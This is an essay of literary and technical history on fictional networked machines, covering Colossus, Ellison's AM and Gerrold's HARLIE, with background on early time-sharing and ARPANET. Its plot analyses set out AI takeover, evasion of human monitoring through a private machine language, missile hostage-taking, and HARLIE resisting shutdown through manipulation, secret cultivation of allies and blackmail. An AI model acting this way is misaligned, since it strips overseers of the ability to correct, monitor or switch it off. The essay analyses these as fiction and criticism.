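# Networked escape and self-spreading machines in science fiction, 1960s to 1990s

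## What could a program do on a network when these stories were written?

From the 1960s to the 1990s, several novels and films depicted computer programs that escaped their makers' control through a network. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), an American defense computer links up with its Soviet counterpart. Three novels from the 1970s, David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) and Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), imagined programs that travel or multiply over data lines. The films *Tron* (1982) and *WarGames* (1983) brought the subject to a mass audience. In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), an artificial intelligence schemes against the limits set on it by the law and its builders. In the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, the military system Skynet turns on humanity.

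We know that some of these works influenced real computing because engineers and officials said so. In other cases, a later invention only resembles something in a novel, which is much weaker evidence of influence because a novelist and an engineer can easily reach the same idea separately. To judge either kind of claim, a reader needs some idea of what computers of the time could do.

### One computer, many typewriters

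A computer in the early 1960s was usually a mainframe, a large machine with its own room. *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)* (Walden and Van Vleck, 2011) describes the one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), an IBM 7094 that cost about $3.5 million. Its standard memory held some 32,000 words of 36 bits each, or roughly 147 kilobytes. In the early 1960s, MIT could use its IBM machine for one eight-hour shift a day. About forty other New England colleges shared the second shift, and IBM kept the third.

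In batch processing, programmers handed in decks of punched cards, a smaller computer transferred the cards to tape, and the mainframe ran the jobs on the tape one after another. Each job had the whole mainframe while it ran. Programmers did not use the machine directly. They learned of mistakes from the printout, corrected the cards and submitted them again.

Time-sharing let many users share one large computer at once. Fernando Corbató's group at MIT demonstrated a version in November 1961, with four electric typewriters as terminals. A control program called the supervisor gave one user's program a turn on the processor, moved it out to tape, and brought in the next user's program, repeating the cycle for each user. The later system, with faster storage, served about 30 users.

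Sharing a machine meant keeping the users' programs apart. At MIT's request, IBM altered the hardware so that ordinary programs ran in one bank of memory and the supervisor in another. The hardware blocked many instructions in the users' bank, including every instruction that operated a tape drive, a disk or a terminal. A program that needed a file had to ask the supervisor for it. This protection was incomplete. In 1966 an administrator's mistake swapped the password file with the message of the day, so everyone who logged in saw everyone else's password. A user named Bill Mathews noticed and stopped the leak by typing in a single instruction that was known to freeze the entire computer. Any other user could have frozen it the same way at any time, including maliciously.

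By 1963 terminals no longer had to be in the same building as the computer. A modem turns the signals of a computer or terminal into tones that a telephone line can carry, and a second modem turns them back, so staff at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey could later dial in to the MIT machine. Their terminal was a typewriter with no processor or memory, so a program at MIT could print a message there but could not move there and run. The Computer History Museum's *Timeline of Computer History* compares these systems to hubs with spokes running out to the users, and says the hubs generally could not connect to one another.

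Computers could place telephone calls as well as receive them. A General Electric manual, *Automatic Calling Unit (ACU)*, sets out the steps for a telephone-company device whose specification dates from 1964. The unit obtains a dial tone when the computer requests a call, dials the digits the computer sends, waits for and detects an answer, and then hands over the line. A story in which a program calls other computers at night, with nobody in the room, therefore describes something mid-1960s equipment could do. The computer at the other end still needed a modem ready to answer, an account the program could log in to, and the ability to run the caller's code.

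Slow connections were another obstacle. Teletype terminals on the MIT system worked at 110 bits a second. At that rate, sending the contents of a standard 7094's memory would have taken about three hours, and those of its 36-megabyte disk about a month.

### The first links between computers

The ARPANET, the US research network from which the internet grew, connected computers to one another. According to the journalism institute Poynter (2014), its first four sites were the University of California campuses at Los Angeles and Santa Barbara, the research institute SRI and the University of Utah. Leonard Kleinrock's *The Day the Infant Internet Uttered its First Words* reproduces the log of the first message. At 22:30 on October 29, 1969, Charley Kline, a student programmer in Kleinrock's group at Los Angeles, tried to log in to the machine at SRI. The letters "l" and "o" arrived, and then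 the system crashed. The full login worked about an hour later.

In that first exchange, a person used a distant computer, which falls far short of a program moving to one. The two machines, an SDS Sigma 7 and an SDS 940, had different instruction sets, so machine code written for one would not run on the other. But the network's leased lines carried 50,000 bits a second, and at full speed they could transfer the memory contents that took three hours by teletype in under half a minute.

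The network stayed tiny for years. In the table below, the counts up to 1977 come from *Hobbes' Internet Timeline v3.3*. Those from 1982 on come from *Internet Growth (1981-1991)* (Lottor, 1992), a memo based on the network's official tables and automated surveys. The counts exclude private and military systems outside the ARPANET and internet.

| Work | Year | Connected computers at the nearest count |
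|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | 1966 | none; the ARPANET did not exist |
| *When HARLIE Was One* | 1972 | 23 (April 1971) |
| *The Shockwave Rider* | 1975 | 62 (June 1974) |
| *The Adolescence of P-1* | 1977 | 111 (March 1977) |
| *Tron* | 1982 | 235 (May 1982) |
| *WarGames* | 1983 | 562 (August 1983) |
| *Neuromancer*, *The Terminator* | 1984 | 1,024 (October 1984) |
| *Terminator 2* | 1991 | 535,000 (July 1991) |

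The novelists of the 1970s had a real network to look at, but a program could have reached at most about a hundred computers on it. The nationwide networks in their books were extrapolations.

### Moving, copying and spreading out

"Escape" covers several mechanisms, which differ most in what it would take to undo them. A travelling or copied program's host is the computer it runs on.

A relocating program moves from one host to another and leaves no copy behind, as the first version of Creeper did in an ARPANET experiment in the early 1970s. Only one copy exists at a time, so anyone who finds the computer it is on before it moves again can stop it.

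A self-copying program makes working copies of itself, on the same computer or on others. For example, a program might read its own file, write the contents to a new file under a different name and start that file running. Each copy can then do the same, and erasing one doesn't affect the other.

A distributed program is one program whose parts run on several computers and exchange data. Ten machines might produce a weather forecast together, each calculating one region and sending the figures along its borders to the machines handling adjacent regions. If one machine fails, the forecast is missing that region, and whether the other nine can continue depends on how the programmers wrote the program. Ten separate copies of a forecasting program would not be a distributed program, because each could run without the others.

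Real programs can combine these traits, and the words "worm" and "virus" cut across them. The present distinction is the one that the computer scientist Eugene Spafford draws: Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, defines a worm as a program that runs on its own and travels from machine to machine across network connections. It may have parts of itself running on many machines, and it leaves other programs unaltered. His standard example of a damaging one is the Internet Worm of November 1988, which copied itself onto thousands of computers and clogged them. (Lottor's count for the month before is 56,000.)

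A virus is a piece of code that inserts copies of itself into other programs and cannot run without them. When Spafford wrote, viruses were typically 200 to 4,000 bytes long. A virus might, for example, attach itself to a game on a floppy disk and change the game's starting instructions. When the player starts the game, the viral code runs first, copies itself into another program on the disk, and then starts the game. The player sees nothing unusual, except perhaps that a file has grown. The virus can spread without a network because people carry disks between computers.

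The definition of a computer virus is not clear-cut. Fred Cohen formally defined the term in 1983 while a graduate student, but Spafford objects that his definition is so broad that it includes any program capable of reproducing, even compilers and text editors. Fiction uses the term even more loosely. Gerrold's novel used "virus" years before Cohen did, for something that does not fit the present meaning.

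### Von Neumann's self-building machine

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine can build another machine as complicated as itself, unlike a car factory, which is more complicated than the cars it makes. Scientific American's *When did the term 'computer virus' arise?* traces the idea of reproducing programs to a paper he presented in 1949. His machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a coded description tells it to build; a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it; and a controller, which runs the other two in order. It also carries a tape that describes all three devices but not the tape itself. The controller first has the constructor read the tape and build a new constructor, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate the tape and puts the duplicate into the new machine, which now has everything its parent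 had. Because the tape is copied separately, it doesn't have to contain a complete description of itself, which would never end. Von Neumann worked this out for an idealized grid of cells, so the result shows what is possible in principle, not that anyone could build such a machine from metal. Copying is easier for software, because a program's file already is its description and every computer can copy files.

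### Joe, the telephone network and Mike

The best-known networked machines in earlier fiction do not reproduce, which is a little surprising given how early that proof came. They work through connections people had already made for them.

In Murray Leinster's *A Logic Named Joe* (1946), households have a "logic", a screen with keys, wired to "the tank", a building full of recorded facts and relays (electrical switches) that is joined to other tanks across the country. Joe is a logic with a manufacturing flaw too small for any gauge to detect. When a family leaves it switched on, it explores the tank, closes relays there and disables the censor circuits, so that every logic in town offers to tell anyone how to do anything. People who ask get an undetectable way to poison a wife, a counterfeiting device and plans for robbing banks. Joe bears nobody ill will. The narrator, a repairman, insists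 that it only "wants to work right", unlike the robots in other stories that decide to replace the human race.

Joe never leaves its box, so when the father of the family turns it off for the evening, the trouble stops everywhere at once. It starts again when the children turn Joe back on. The technicians, who do not know that Joe exists, struggle to block the most dangerous records and relays a few at a time. The repairman tells them to shut down the whole tank, but one of them answers that they cannot because every business office depends on it. The repairman works out that only a logic could have set the relays, asks a coin-operated logic where the unusual one is, gets a truthful answer and carries Joe off to his cellar. The Computer History Museum points out that the ARPANET, unlike the tank, had no single machine connected to all the others.

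In Arthur C. Clarke's 1960s short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", engineers link the world's telephone systems by satellite, and the combined network comes to life. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* quotes a summary by the journalist John Markoff, in which the network behaves like a newborn baby and causes chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. The network itself is the creature, so it has nothing to escape from and there is no single machine to unplug. History of Information also relays a report that Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, credits the story as an inspiration. The report is second-hand, but if true, it would show influence and not just resemblance.

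Mike, in Robert A. Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), is a single computer that the authorities of a lunar colony keep enlarging. They install it to calculate the flight paths of cargo ships, find that the work takes up less than one percent of its time, and add memory, processing units and the power to direct other computers, until it "woke up". The authorities do not notice and keep giving it new jobs. About a year later, it runs the colony's telephones, the air, water and sewage of several settlements, and the payroll. Its first known misdeed is a joke, in which it issues a janitor a paycheck that is ten million billion dollars too large. Mike needs no escape route, because the authorities have given it control of the colony's essential services through a series of sensible decisions. It gains only one connection in secret, a private telephone number. The technician Mannie,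 its only friend, attaches one wire, and Mike does the rest of the switching and blocks the circuit so that no other technician can remove it. According to EBSCO's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress by Robert A. Heinlein*, Mike later helps the colonists rebel against Earth.

Joe and Mike have much the same kind of reach and very different weak points, and the later machines vary more widely. Five questions bring out the differences:

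1. How does the machine get out, if it gets out at all? It may break through a barrier, persuade a person to open one, or, like Mike, receive its connections as part of the job.
2. What does it copy or link? A second copy of a program, a remote part of the same program and a mere line to someone else's computer are three different things.
3. Where does it run? Joe's influence covers a town while Joe itself sits in one apartment.
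4. What does it want? Joe wants to give good service, and that is enough to threaten civilization.
5. What could stop it? For Joe a switch is enough, once somebody knows which switch.

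## How do the defense computers of Colossus and Ellison's AM take control?

Heinlein's Mike gains its powers one job at a time. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, a British novel published the same year, a government gives a computer control of its entire nuclear arsenal all at once and deliberately leaves itself no way to take that control back.

### The handover, the link and the missiles

The scientist Charles Forbin and his team have spent ten years building Colossus for the United States of North America. Its supporters expect it to judge threats faster than any general could, with better information and without anger. SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones* quotes a reassurance from the novel that the machine "cannot act at all as long as there is no threat". According to Speculiction's *Review of Colossus by D.F. Jones* (2026), the President is so confident that he announces a 70 percent cut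 in the armed forces along with the handover to Colossus. Forbin has doubts. Dellinger's *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (2019) retells an exchange in which a colleague suggests banning *Frankenstein* for scientists, and Forbin replies that nonscientists should have to read it.

Colossus lies inside the Rocky Mountains, and once it is running, "no human being can touch Colossus" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1967). In the film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), it has its own nuclear reactor and a moat of radiation. The builders shut the staff out because an enemy agent among them could otherwise switch the machine off. Jack Fisher, a leading mathematician on the project in the novel, is in fact a Soviet spy. SFFWorld finds this kind of excuse for the missing safeguards plausible but not very good.

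Soon after the handover, Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar computer. Its makers did not know it could work this out. The Soviets then reveal their machine, Guardian, and each computer asks its own makers for a direct line to the other. Forbin agrees because studying the other side's defenses seems to fit Colossus's job of defending the country. In the film, according to the technology site Hackaday, the President hopes to learn about the secret Soviet computer, and the Soviets presumably hope to learn about his.

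The two machines begin with elementary mathematics. They soon reach theories beyond anything humans know, and exchange them too fast for the scientists to follow. In the film they also develop a language that only they can read. Both governments had expected to monitor the exchange. Because they can't tell whether their computers are trading proofs or military secrets, they agree to cut the line.

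Both machines demand that the leaders restore the line between them. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas. Each computer could shoot down the missile heading for its own country but refuses to do so until the line is open again. The leaders give in, and the machines destroy the missiles in flight, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.

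Forbin and Kupri, the scientist who created Guardian, see that nobody can get at the computers, but that maintenance crews could secretly disable the missiles, a few at a time, during routine servicing. The machines have Kupri killed and watch Forbin constantly through cameras and microphones. Forbin gets private visits from his colleague Cleo Markham by telling Colossus that humans need regular sex, a need it doesn't understand, and she carries messages to the saboteurs. The plan fails because Colossus notices the tampering. It sets off a doctored warhead in its silo and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. By then it has proclaimed itself ruler of the world and ordered Forbin to build a more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight, whose residents must leave.

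The film keeps this plot but changes who dies. Colossus stops the missile bound for Texas, but the American missile destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town, which the Soviet government blames on a meteorite. The saboteurs also try to overload the computer with an altered test program, and Colossus has the programmers responsible executed. It punishes the tampering with the missiles by detonating two of them, one in each country. It wants its new computer on Crete. It also acquires a synthetic voice, which it uses to offer the world "the peace of plenty and content, or the peace of unburied dead". When it predicts that Forbin will come to love it, he answers "Never!" Jones's novel ends with the same word, but with a question mark.

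### Power without escape

Colossus stays under its mountain throughout, without escaping or copying itself. It acts through missiles that its makers connected, a line that two governments approved, and surveillance equipment that people install because they are afraid to refuse. It even relies on humans to build its successor on the Isle of Wight. The joined machine resembles a distributed program, with parts in two countries. Critics describe the union differently. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* says the two computers become a single entity, whereas the essay *Colossus: The Forbin Project (1970)*, on a University of Southern California site, has Colossus destroying Guardian once their data banks have merged. The sequels treat Guardian as part of Colossus.

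Leinster's Joe also stayed in one place, and it was beaten once a repairman found it. Everyone knows where Colossus is, but this doesn't help them, because rock keeps people out and Colossus retaliates with missiles against anyone who tries a subtler approach. SFFWorld suggests that a present-day Colossus would do more damage as part of the web than as a physical object. It would certainly be harder to locate, but Jones's version rules the world without hiding.

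The only networking the plot requires is a single line between two computers, and Jones wrote the story three years before the ARPANET carried its first message. The University of Southern California essay notes that the film reached theaters a few months after that message and describes the film as an early expression of anxiety about networked computers. The timing may have affected how audiences received the film, but the ARPANET message can't have inspired the story.

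Hackaday asserts that Jones worked with computers during the Second World War and "undoubtedly" named his machine after Colossus, the electronic computer used by British codebreakers at Bletchley Park. Britain kept that computer secret until the mid-1970s, so Jones would have had to know the secret and publish part of it. This is conceivable, since he was a naval officer during the war, but Hackaday offers no evidence, and "colossus" is an obvious name for something enormous.

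### Would a different order have prevented it?

The Next Reel's *Colossus*, an episode of a film podcast, gives the usual interpretation of the story, that the machine is frightening because it doesn't malfunction. The critic Cynthia C. Scott explains the reasoning in the magazine *Strange Horizons*. Colossus must keep the peace. Humans threaten the peace, so the surest way to keep it is to control them, and Colossus has the weapons to do that. In the film, nobody had told Colossus to leave people in charge, and it tells the world that its makers built it to prevent war and that it has now succeeded.

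The literal reading explains a good deal, but it depends on what the order was. Dellinger describes Colossus's job in the novel more narrowly, as reacting automatically to a nuclear attack on the United States of North America. A computer that took that order literally would not destroy Los Angeles. The literal reading works only if the order was to prevent war anywhere, whatever the harm, and if destroying a city does not count as war when only one side attacks.

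Some of what Colossus does goes well beyond keeping the peace. It promises to raise humanity to new heights, and it expects to be loved. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that it develops ambitions of its own, and the University of Southern California essay finds in it a drive for power and self-preservation. These aims could still serve peace, since people who love their ruler are easier to keep at peace, but an order that stretches that far would account for almost any behavior and so explain little. The literal reading fits the first ultimatum and the crushing of the sabotage best, and the grand plans at the end least.

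The Americans let Colossus fire missiles itself instead of only advising the people who fire them, and they sealed it so that they could not take back control. The Soviets, working separately, did much the same with Guardian. Both governments then allowed the two computers to be linked, cut the link, and restored it under threat.

Refusing to link Colossus with Guardian might not have helped, because Colossus already had its missiles when it first asked for the link and could have made its threat then. Guardian wanted the link too. But if the Americans had kept the firing decision for themselves, the computers would have had nothing to threaten anyone with, and the leaders could have cut the link for good.

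If Colossus's orders had included an absolute duty to shoot down any missile heading for its own country, Texas would have been saved, because the first ultimatum works only if each machine lets the other's missile through. But the Americans could write orders only for Colossus, so Guardian could still have let the American missile through. Colossus could also still have set off warheads in their silos. A ban on killing the nation's own citizens would have ruled out those detonations and protected Los Angeles from Colossus, but each machine could still have held the other country's population hostage. An order to obey the President would have covered more cases, but it would have defeated the point of the project, which was promoted as a way to take the decision away from an emotional human being.

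Each rewording of Colossus's order blocks only one route to control, so whoever wrote it would have had to foresee every route. Colossus exceeds its designers' expectations before it fires anything, which gives Forbin's side fair warning, but by then they have already given up the power to correct the order. A machine with nearly any task also has a reason to resist being switched off, which AI-risk writers later discussed in terms of instrumental goals.

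### Peace at the price of freedom

Colossus ends war, and critics disagree about how to interpret that. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says the film has the usual message of such stories, that people do better to stay human and foolish, even at the risk of a third world war, than to give up their autonomy to machines. Hackaday describes as striking that these computers, unlike most of their kind in fiction, appear to have succeeded. The Dissolve's *Part Eight* compares the film with Jean-Luc Godard's *Alphaville* (1965), in which the computer Alpha 60 executes dissenters for behaving illogically, and calls *Colossus* a story of good intentions going awry.

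The University of Southern California essay is the harshest, calling the film's warning obvious and its premise implausible, since viewers must believe that both superpowers gave up control of their missiles for good and that almost nobody objected. The essay also criticizes the film for sparing the scientists, Forbin above all, from any blame, and connects their calm to the faith in automation that kept the American war machine running in Vietnam. This criticism fits the novel less well, because Jones's Forbin has misgivings from the start and asks Colossus to kill him after the destruction of Los Angeles.

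SFFWorld doubts that the world's powers would accept rule by a machine, even for the greater good. In the first novel, Colossus rules them through fear and doesn't need their acceptance. Speculiction at first wondered whether the book had an ending, then decided that Jones had followed the idea to its logical conclusion. The machine wins, and the novel leaves open only whether people will mind being ruled by it.

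Jones took up that doubt eight years later in *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), in which the Isle of Wight machine has abolished war and poverty and a Sect worships it as a god. It keeps everyone under surveillance and, according to Hachette's publisher's description, has banned art. It also runs cruel experiments to understand emotion. In one that Dellinger describes, it tests whether an artist will give up his life to try to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he does.

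Forbin has accepted the rule of Colossus, but Cleo, now his wife, belongs to the resistance. Help arrives by radio from Mars as a mathematical problem. Blake, Forbin's colleague on the Colossus staff, enters the problem, and Colossus breaks down. The rock around the machine kept people from touching it but could not block harmful input, because Colossus had always needed information from outside. As it fails, it tries to warn Forbin about a danger from space that it had been preparing to meet. Blake promptly uses a fleet of automated warships to threaten the world's capitals.

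In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians come to take half of Earth's oxygen, which would kill about a quarter of humanity. Blake and a small team break into the old site in Colorado and restart the original Colossus. The old machine is the closest thing to a backup copy in the trilogy, and humans restore it. Colossus calculates that people will need Mars as a refuge when the Sun expands, and at first it recommends letting the Martians proceed. Forbin dies destroying their oxygen collector with a battleship's guns. Colossus then agrees with the Martians on a slower extraction that spares the population. According to Dellinger's summary, it remains humanity's guardian until people have learned enough to guard themselves.

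Taken alone, the 1966 novel is about a mistake that nobody can undo. In the sequels people do undo it, but that comes to look like the greater mistake, and Colossus seems closer to a stern guardian than a tyrant. I hesitate to call this a change of heart in the machine, because its first answer is still to sacrifice a quarter of the living for a distant future. Jones also justifies Colossus by inventing an enemy that only it could handle, which has little bearing on whether the President should have given it control of the missiles.

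### AM

In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (*IF*, March 1967), the superpowers' computers also join up. The United States, the Soviet Union and China are fighting a third world war so vast that each needs a computer to coordinate its weapons and troops. Each builds one underground and keeps extending it, until the machines fill caverns and corridors throughout the planet. One of them becomes conscious, absorbs the other two and kills everyone on Earth except five people. It makes those five practically immortal and has been torturing them for 109 years when the story opens.

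Ellison's story closely resembles *Colossus*, but no one has documented that he borrowed from it. The American edition of Jones's novel came out in January 1967, two months before the date on the magazine that published Ellison's story, though the British edition was a little older. Ellison traced his story to a friend's caption for a cartoon of a rag doll without a mouth and to a drawing of a mouthless figure, neither of which has anything to do with computers. Two writers in the middle of the Cold War could easily have wondered independently what the two sides' machines would do if they made contact.

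The meaning of AM's name changes as the computer's position does. The letters first stand for Allied Mastercomputer, a military machine, then for Adaptive Manipulator, and then for Aggressive Menace, which is what frightened people call it. Finally, the machine takes its name to mean the word "am", as in "I think, therefore I am".

Colossus bargains with people and mostly lets those who obey it live, whereas AM wants only to make its victims suffer. Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* reproduces AM's most famous speech, in which it says its hatred far exceeds the 387.44 million miles of printed circuits that fill its complex. Ted, the narrator, comes to believe that AM hates people because they gave it a mind and enormous power but no way to move about or create. Ted is unreliable, since AM has altered his mind and he insists that it hasn't, but Ellison supported his explanation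 in an interview, saying that AM "can't go anywhere, it can't do anything, it's trapped". AM's whole grievance is that it can't leave, so although it fills the inside of a planet, it doesn't escape either.

As in *Colossus*, the people in Ellison's story build a computer to run a war, connect it to the weapons, and keep adding to it. But AM links itself to the other computers without anyone's approval, so nobody like Forbin has a chance to refuse. Better orders would not have helped, because AM isn't following anyone's instructions when it kills, not even too literally. Tighter restrictions would presumably have given it more to resent. The remaining options were to keep the weapons out of its reach or never to build a machine that could suffer.

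AM is the weaker of the two as a warning about computers, because its story needs a machine that is conscious and feels humiliated. Scientific American notes that many neuroscientists think consciousness may not require biological tissue, so a conscious machine isn't an absurd premise. But the takeover in *Colossus* would work the same way if the computer weren't conscious. Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, which came later, is closer to AM, since it is a military system that becomes conscious and turns on everyone.

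Literary critics have mostly ignored the engineering. Charles Brady read AM as a symbol of God, and Jeremy Withers has traced the story's debt to Dante's *Inferno*. Ellison called it a warning about the misuse of technology, but he emphasized its ending. AM can stop its captives from killing themselves, but it isn't quick enough to stop them from killing one another, and it cannot revive the dead. Ted, one of the captives, realizes this. He and another captive, Ellen, kill the others, and then he kills her. AM turns him into a soft, slow creature with no mouth so that he can never kill again.

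## How does HARLIE argue against being switched off?

Unlike Colossus and AM, which nobody can reach to switch off, the computer in David Gerrold's novel *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) sits in a company laboratory, has no weapons, and stays on only as long as his owners pay for him. HARLIE therefore relies on talking. He spends most of the book discussing God, love, sanity and what a human being is, while also working over the telephone lines.

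### Four stories and two versions

Gerrold built the book out of four stories he had sold to the magazine *Galaxy*, making it what science fiction readers call a fix-up. "Oracle for a White Rabbit" appeared in 1969 and "The GOD Machine" in 1970, according to Novotny (2019), in *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold*. "For G.O.D.'s Sake" and "The Trouble with G.O.D." followed in 1972. The book club edition came out in July 1972 and the Ballantine paperback in October, according to Author Wars' *When Harlie Was One*.

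Gerrold then rewrote the novel, and Bantam published the new version in 1988 as *When H.A.R.L.I.E. Was One (Release 2.0)*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on Gerrold says the rewrite improves the telling and updates the technology but doesn't make the artificial intelligence much more sophisticated. In a preface to the 2014 reissue, Gerrold advises readers to avoid the original.

Most reviewers know only one version of the book. Novotny's plot summary seems to follow the 1972 edition, since it uses that edition's form of HARLIE's name, Human Analogue Robot, Life Input Equivalents. The longest critical essay, *Book Review* on the GMGauthier site, is about Release 2.0.

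### An expensive machine that writes poetry

In the 1972 novel, the firm Human Analogue Computers has designed HARLIE to be the first self-aware, self-programming computer. David Auberson, a research psychologist, runs the project with the design engineer Don Handley. At first HARLIE seems to have a fault, because he periodically "trips out" and produces strange verse. Apbsal's blog review *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold* (2019), drawing on the 1969 story, explains that he is deliberately distorting his senses, as if he had taken a drug, because he wants to understand people, who are not rational. This exasperates Auberson, who designed him to be rational.

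The directors complain that HARLIE has cost a great deal and earned nothing. Carl Elzer, the newest member of the board, suggests shutting him down and selling the parts, and Dorne, the chairman, is inclined to agree. They tell Auberson to prove that HARLIE can make a profit. According to Novotny, Elzer and Dorne have by then decided to shut him down.

### A person, an asset, the designer of a god

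HARLIE begins his defense by asking Auberson the purpose of human existence, and Auberson has no answer. In the magazine story the question is more pointed: if the program's purpose is to be rational, what is the programmer's? This works as an argument even if nobody in the book presents it as one. The directors want to end HARLIE because he serves no purpose they recognize, but Auberson, who is defending him, can't name the purpose of his own life. If people may go on living without a purpose, the directors need some other reason to treat HARLIE differently.

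The obvious reason to switch HARLIE off would be that he isn't a person. In Release 2.0, Auberson insists that any body with a rational consciousness, whether carbon or silicon, is a human being. The GMGauthier review complains that hardly anyone in the novel resists this or asks what "sentient" means. Drawing on Aristotle, it argues that a living being's mind and body are inseparable, so no mind like ours could exist in a cabinet of circuits. Elzer could argue against HARLIE's personhood without so strong a claim. HARLIE's makers built him to be an analogue of a human being, and a good imitation would produce poems and searching questions whether or not it was conscious.

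Even if HARLIE were a person, that would not make him good. According to the publisher's synopsis at Worlds Without End, he has ethics but, by his own admission, no morals. A Goodreads reviewer of the 1972 edition of *When H.A.R.L.I.E. Was One* quotes the book as calling morality "an artifice--an invention."

Even if Elzer conceded all of this, HARLIE would still be losing money, so he also has to show that he is useful. In Apbsal's account, HARLIE finds a way to support himself by controlling other computers, which frightens people so much that they want to shut him off. Novotny instead emphasizes the board's worry about cost and Auberson and Handley's worry about control, but in both accounts HARLIE's most valuable skill is also the one that most alarms people.

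HARLIE's appeal to usefulness is hard to reconcile with his appeal to personhood, because a person has a claim to go on living even when he is no use to anyone. By arguing that he can cover his costs, HARLIE more or less accepts that the company may switch off anything that doesn't, so he is safe only until it finds a cheaper replacement.

His third argument is meant to end that danger. He has 180,000 feet of specifications printed, about 34 miles of paper, for a new device called the G.O.D., or Graphic Omniscient Device. In the 1972 version, it would give him access to all knowledge, so that he could solve every problem and become a sort of God to humanity. If the company built the G.O.D., it would have to keep HARLIE, because he is the one who would use it. Solving every problem would also outweigh any figure in Elzer's accounts.

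Auberson pitches the G.O.D. to the board in Release 2.0. The GMGauthier review compares what he promises to Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that knows the state of every particle and can calculate the whole future from it. The G.O.D. would work out what each person should eat for breakfast. Auberson tells Elzer that although he may not rely on God to run his business from day to day, G.O.D. will run it.

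The GMGauthier review objects that this amounts to a despot with good intentions, who decides what people need and calculates the greatest good of the greatest number without consulting them. HARLIE claims to have read practically everything, yet he never mentions the standard objections to that kind of calculation. The review attributes this to gaps in Gerrold's own reading. That may be right, but within the story HARLIE also has a motive to leave the objections out, since he wants the job of making these decisions.

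HARLIE's printout also raises some doubt about his competence. It throws the company and its branches across the country into an uproar that he seems not to have foreseen. Unless he wanted the uproar, this counts against his proposal to manage the world.

### What he does besides arguing

HARLIE can act outside the laboratory because he has a telephone connection. 3OHA's *Malware in 1970s science fiction* (2022) quotes dialogue from the book, without saying which edition, in which one character proposes leaving out the phone link to the data banks. Another replies that they need it in both directions, because "any other way just wouldn't be efficient enough." The same speaker admits that one programmer can breach any safeguard another sets up. Elsewhere in the quoted passages, a colleague tells Auberson how a program could search other companies' machines and steal or alter what it finds.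 The speech is about a program called VIRUS, which has since become the best-known thing in the book.

In the 1972 novel, Auberson discovers that HARLIE is connecting to computers outside the company and reprogramming them. This lets HARLIE act through other machines, but he still runs only on his own. The plot depends on people being able to switch him off, which they could not do if a second HARLIE were running on somebody else's machine. Leinster's Joe can likewise cause trouble all over town, but he stops when the family turns him off.

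HARLIE also tries to influence the people around him. He plays matchmaker between Auberson and Annie Stimson, Dorne's executive secretary. He makes so little effort to hide this that, in Novotny's reading, he appears to want Auberson to know. He has also been writing secretly to Stanley Kroft, the scientist whose "hyper-state" process made HARLIE's self-awareness possible.

At the board meeting, Auberson is sure that HARLIE is finished. But Kroft, whom HARLIE has been cultivating in private, turns out to be a major shareholder and bullies the directors into accepting the G.O.D. proposal. In this version, Kroft's power as a shareholder decides the vote, not HARLIE's arguments.

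In Release 2.0, HARLIE also uses blackmail. Eden (2022), in *Book Review*, calls a computer that can reason and blackmail "the stuff of nightmares", and the GMGauthier review describes Auberson's anger when HARLIE resorts to it. Novotny's summary of the earlier version doesn't mention blackmail, but a summary that short could easily leave it out. A computer that can get into people's records is well placed to collect the secrets that blackmail requires.

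After the vote in the 1972 novel, the humans learn that the G.O.D. they approved will be useful mainly to HARLIE and will not save humanity in the way Auberson had imagined. HARLIE has been secretly directing events throughout, and Auberson reflects that humanity may need to find itself a "new game".

One Goodreads reviewer, who had not read the new ending, says Gerrold changed it for Release 2.0. In that version, the board still approves the machine and Auberson still talks about needing a new game. HARLIE is more sympathetic in the GMGauthier review's account, because he alone understands that becoming a god will leave him as remote from Auberson and Handley as God is from people, and he doesn't like the idea.

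### Could Auberson have known?

HARLIE uses persuasion when he gives people reasons they can examine and reject, as with his questions about human purpose. He also manipulates people by arranging what they see, whom they love or what they stand to lose so that they decide as he wants. His blackmail and secret letters are manipulation in this sense, but the love affair is harder to classify. According to Worlds Without End's synopsis, HARLIE helped Auberson learn how to love, which was a real kindness. But Auberson's job was to make the case for keeping HARLIE, and the woman worked for the man who wanted HARLIE switched off.

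The board votes on the G.O.D., a machine that only its designer, HARLIE, understands. The proposal looks like persuasion because HARLIE hands over the full specifications, but at six lines to the inch, which was usual for printers of the period, these run to about 13 million lines. Someone reading a line a second without sleeping would need five months to read them, and would then have to decide whether they were true.

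Everyone who might have checked HARLIE is compromised in some way. Kroft knows the underlying science best, but he is HARLIE's secret correspondent. Auberson has come to love HARLIE more or less as a son. In Release 2.0, Elzer asks whether HARLIE is sane, which is a very good question, but Gerrold has made him such a sniveling villain that the GMGauthier reviewer wondered whether to take it seriously. Annie goes white while Auberson describes the machine to the board, but she says nothing. The same review counts some 637 uses of "know", "knowing" and "knowledge" and complains that neither Auberson nor HARLIE ever asks what it is to know something. A philosopher would see a gap in the theory, but it is also a practical failure for Auberson, who never works out what HARLIE would do differently if he were deceiving him.

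Handley might have been able to check the G.O.D. design independently by cutting the outside lines, giving one small part of the design to engineers who had never communicated with HARLIE, and comparing their results with HARLIE's. Nothing in the accounts of either version suggests that anyone tries this. The characters learn whom the machine serves only after they have agreed to build it.

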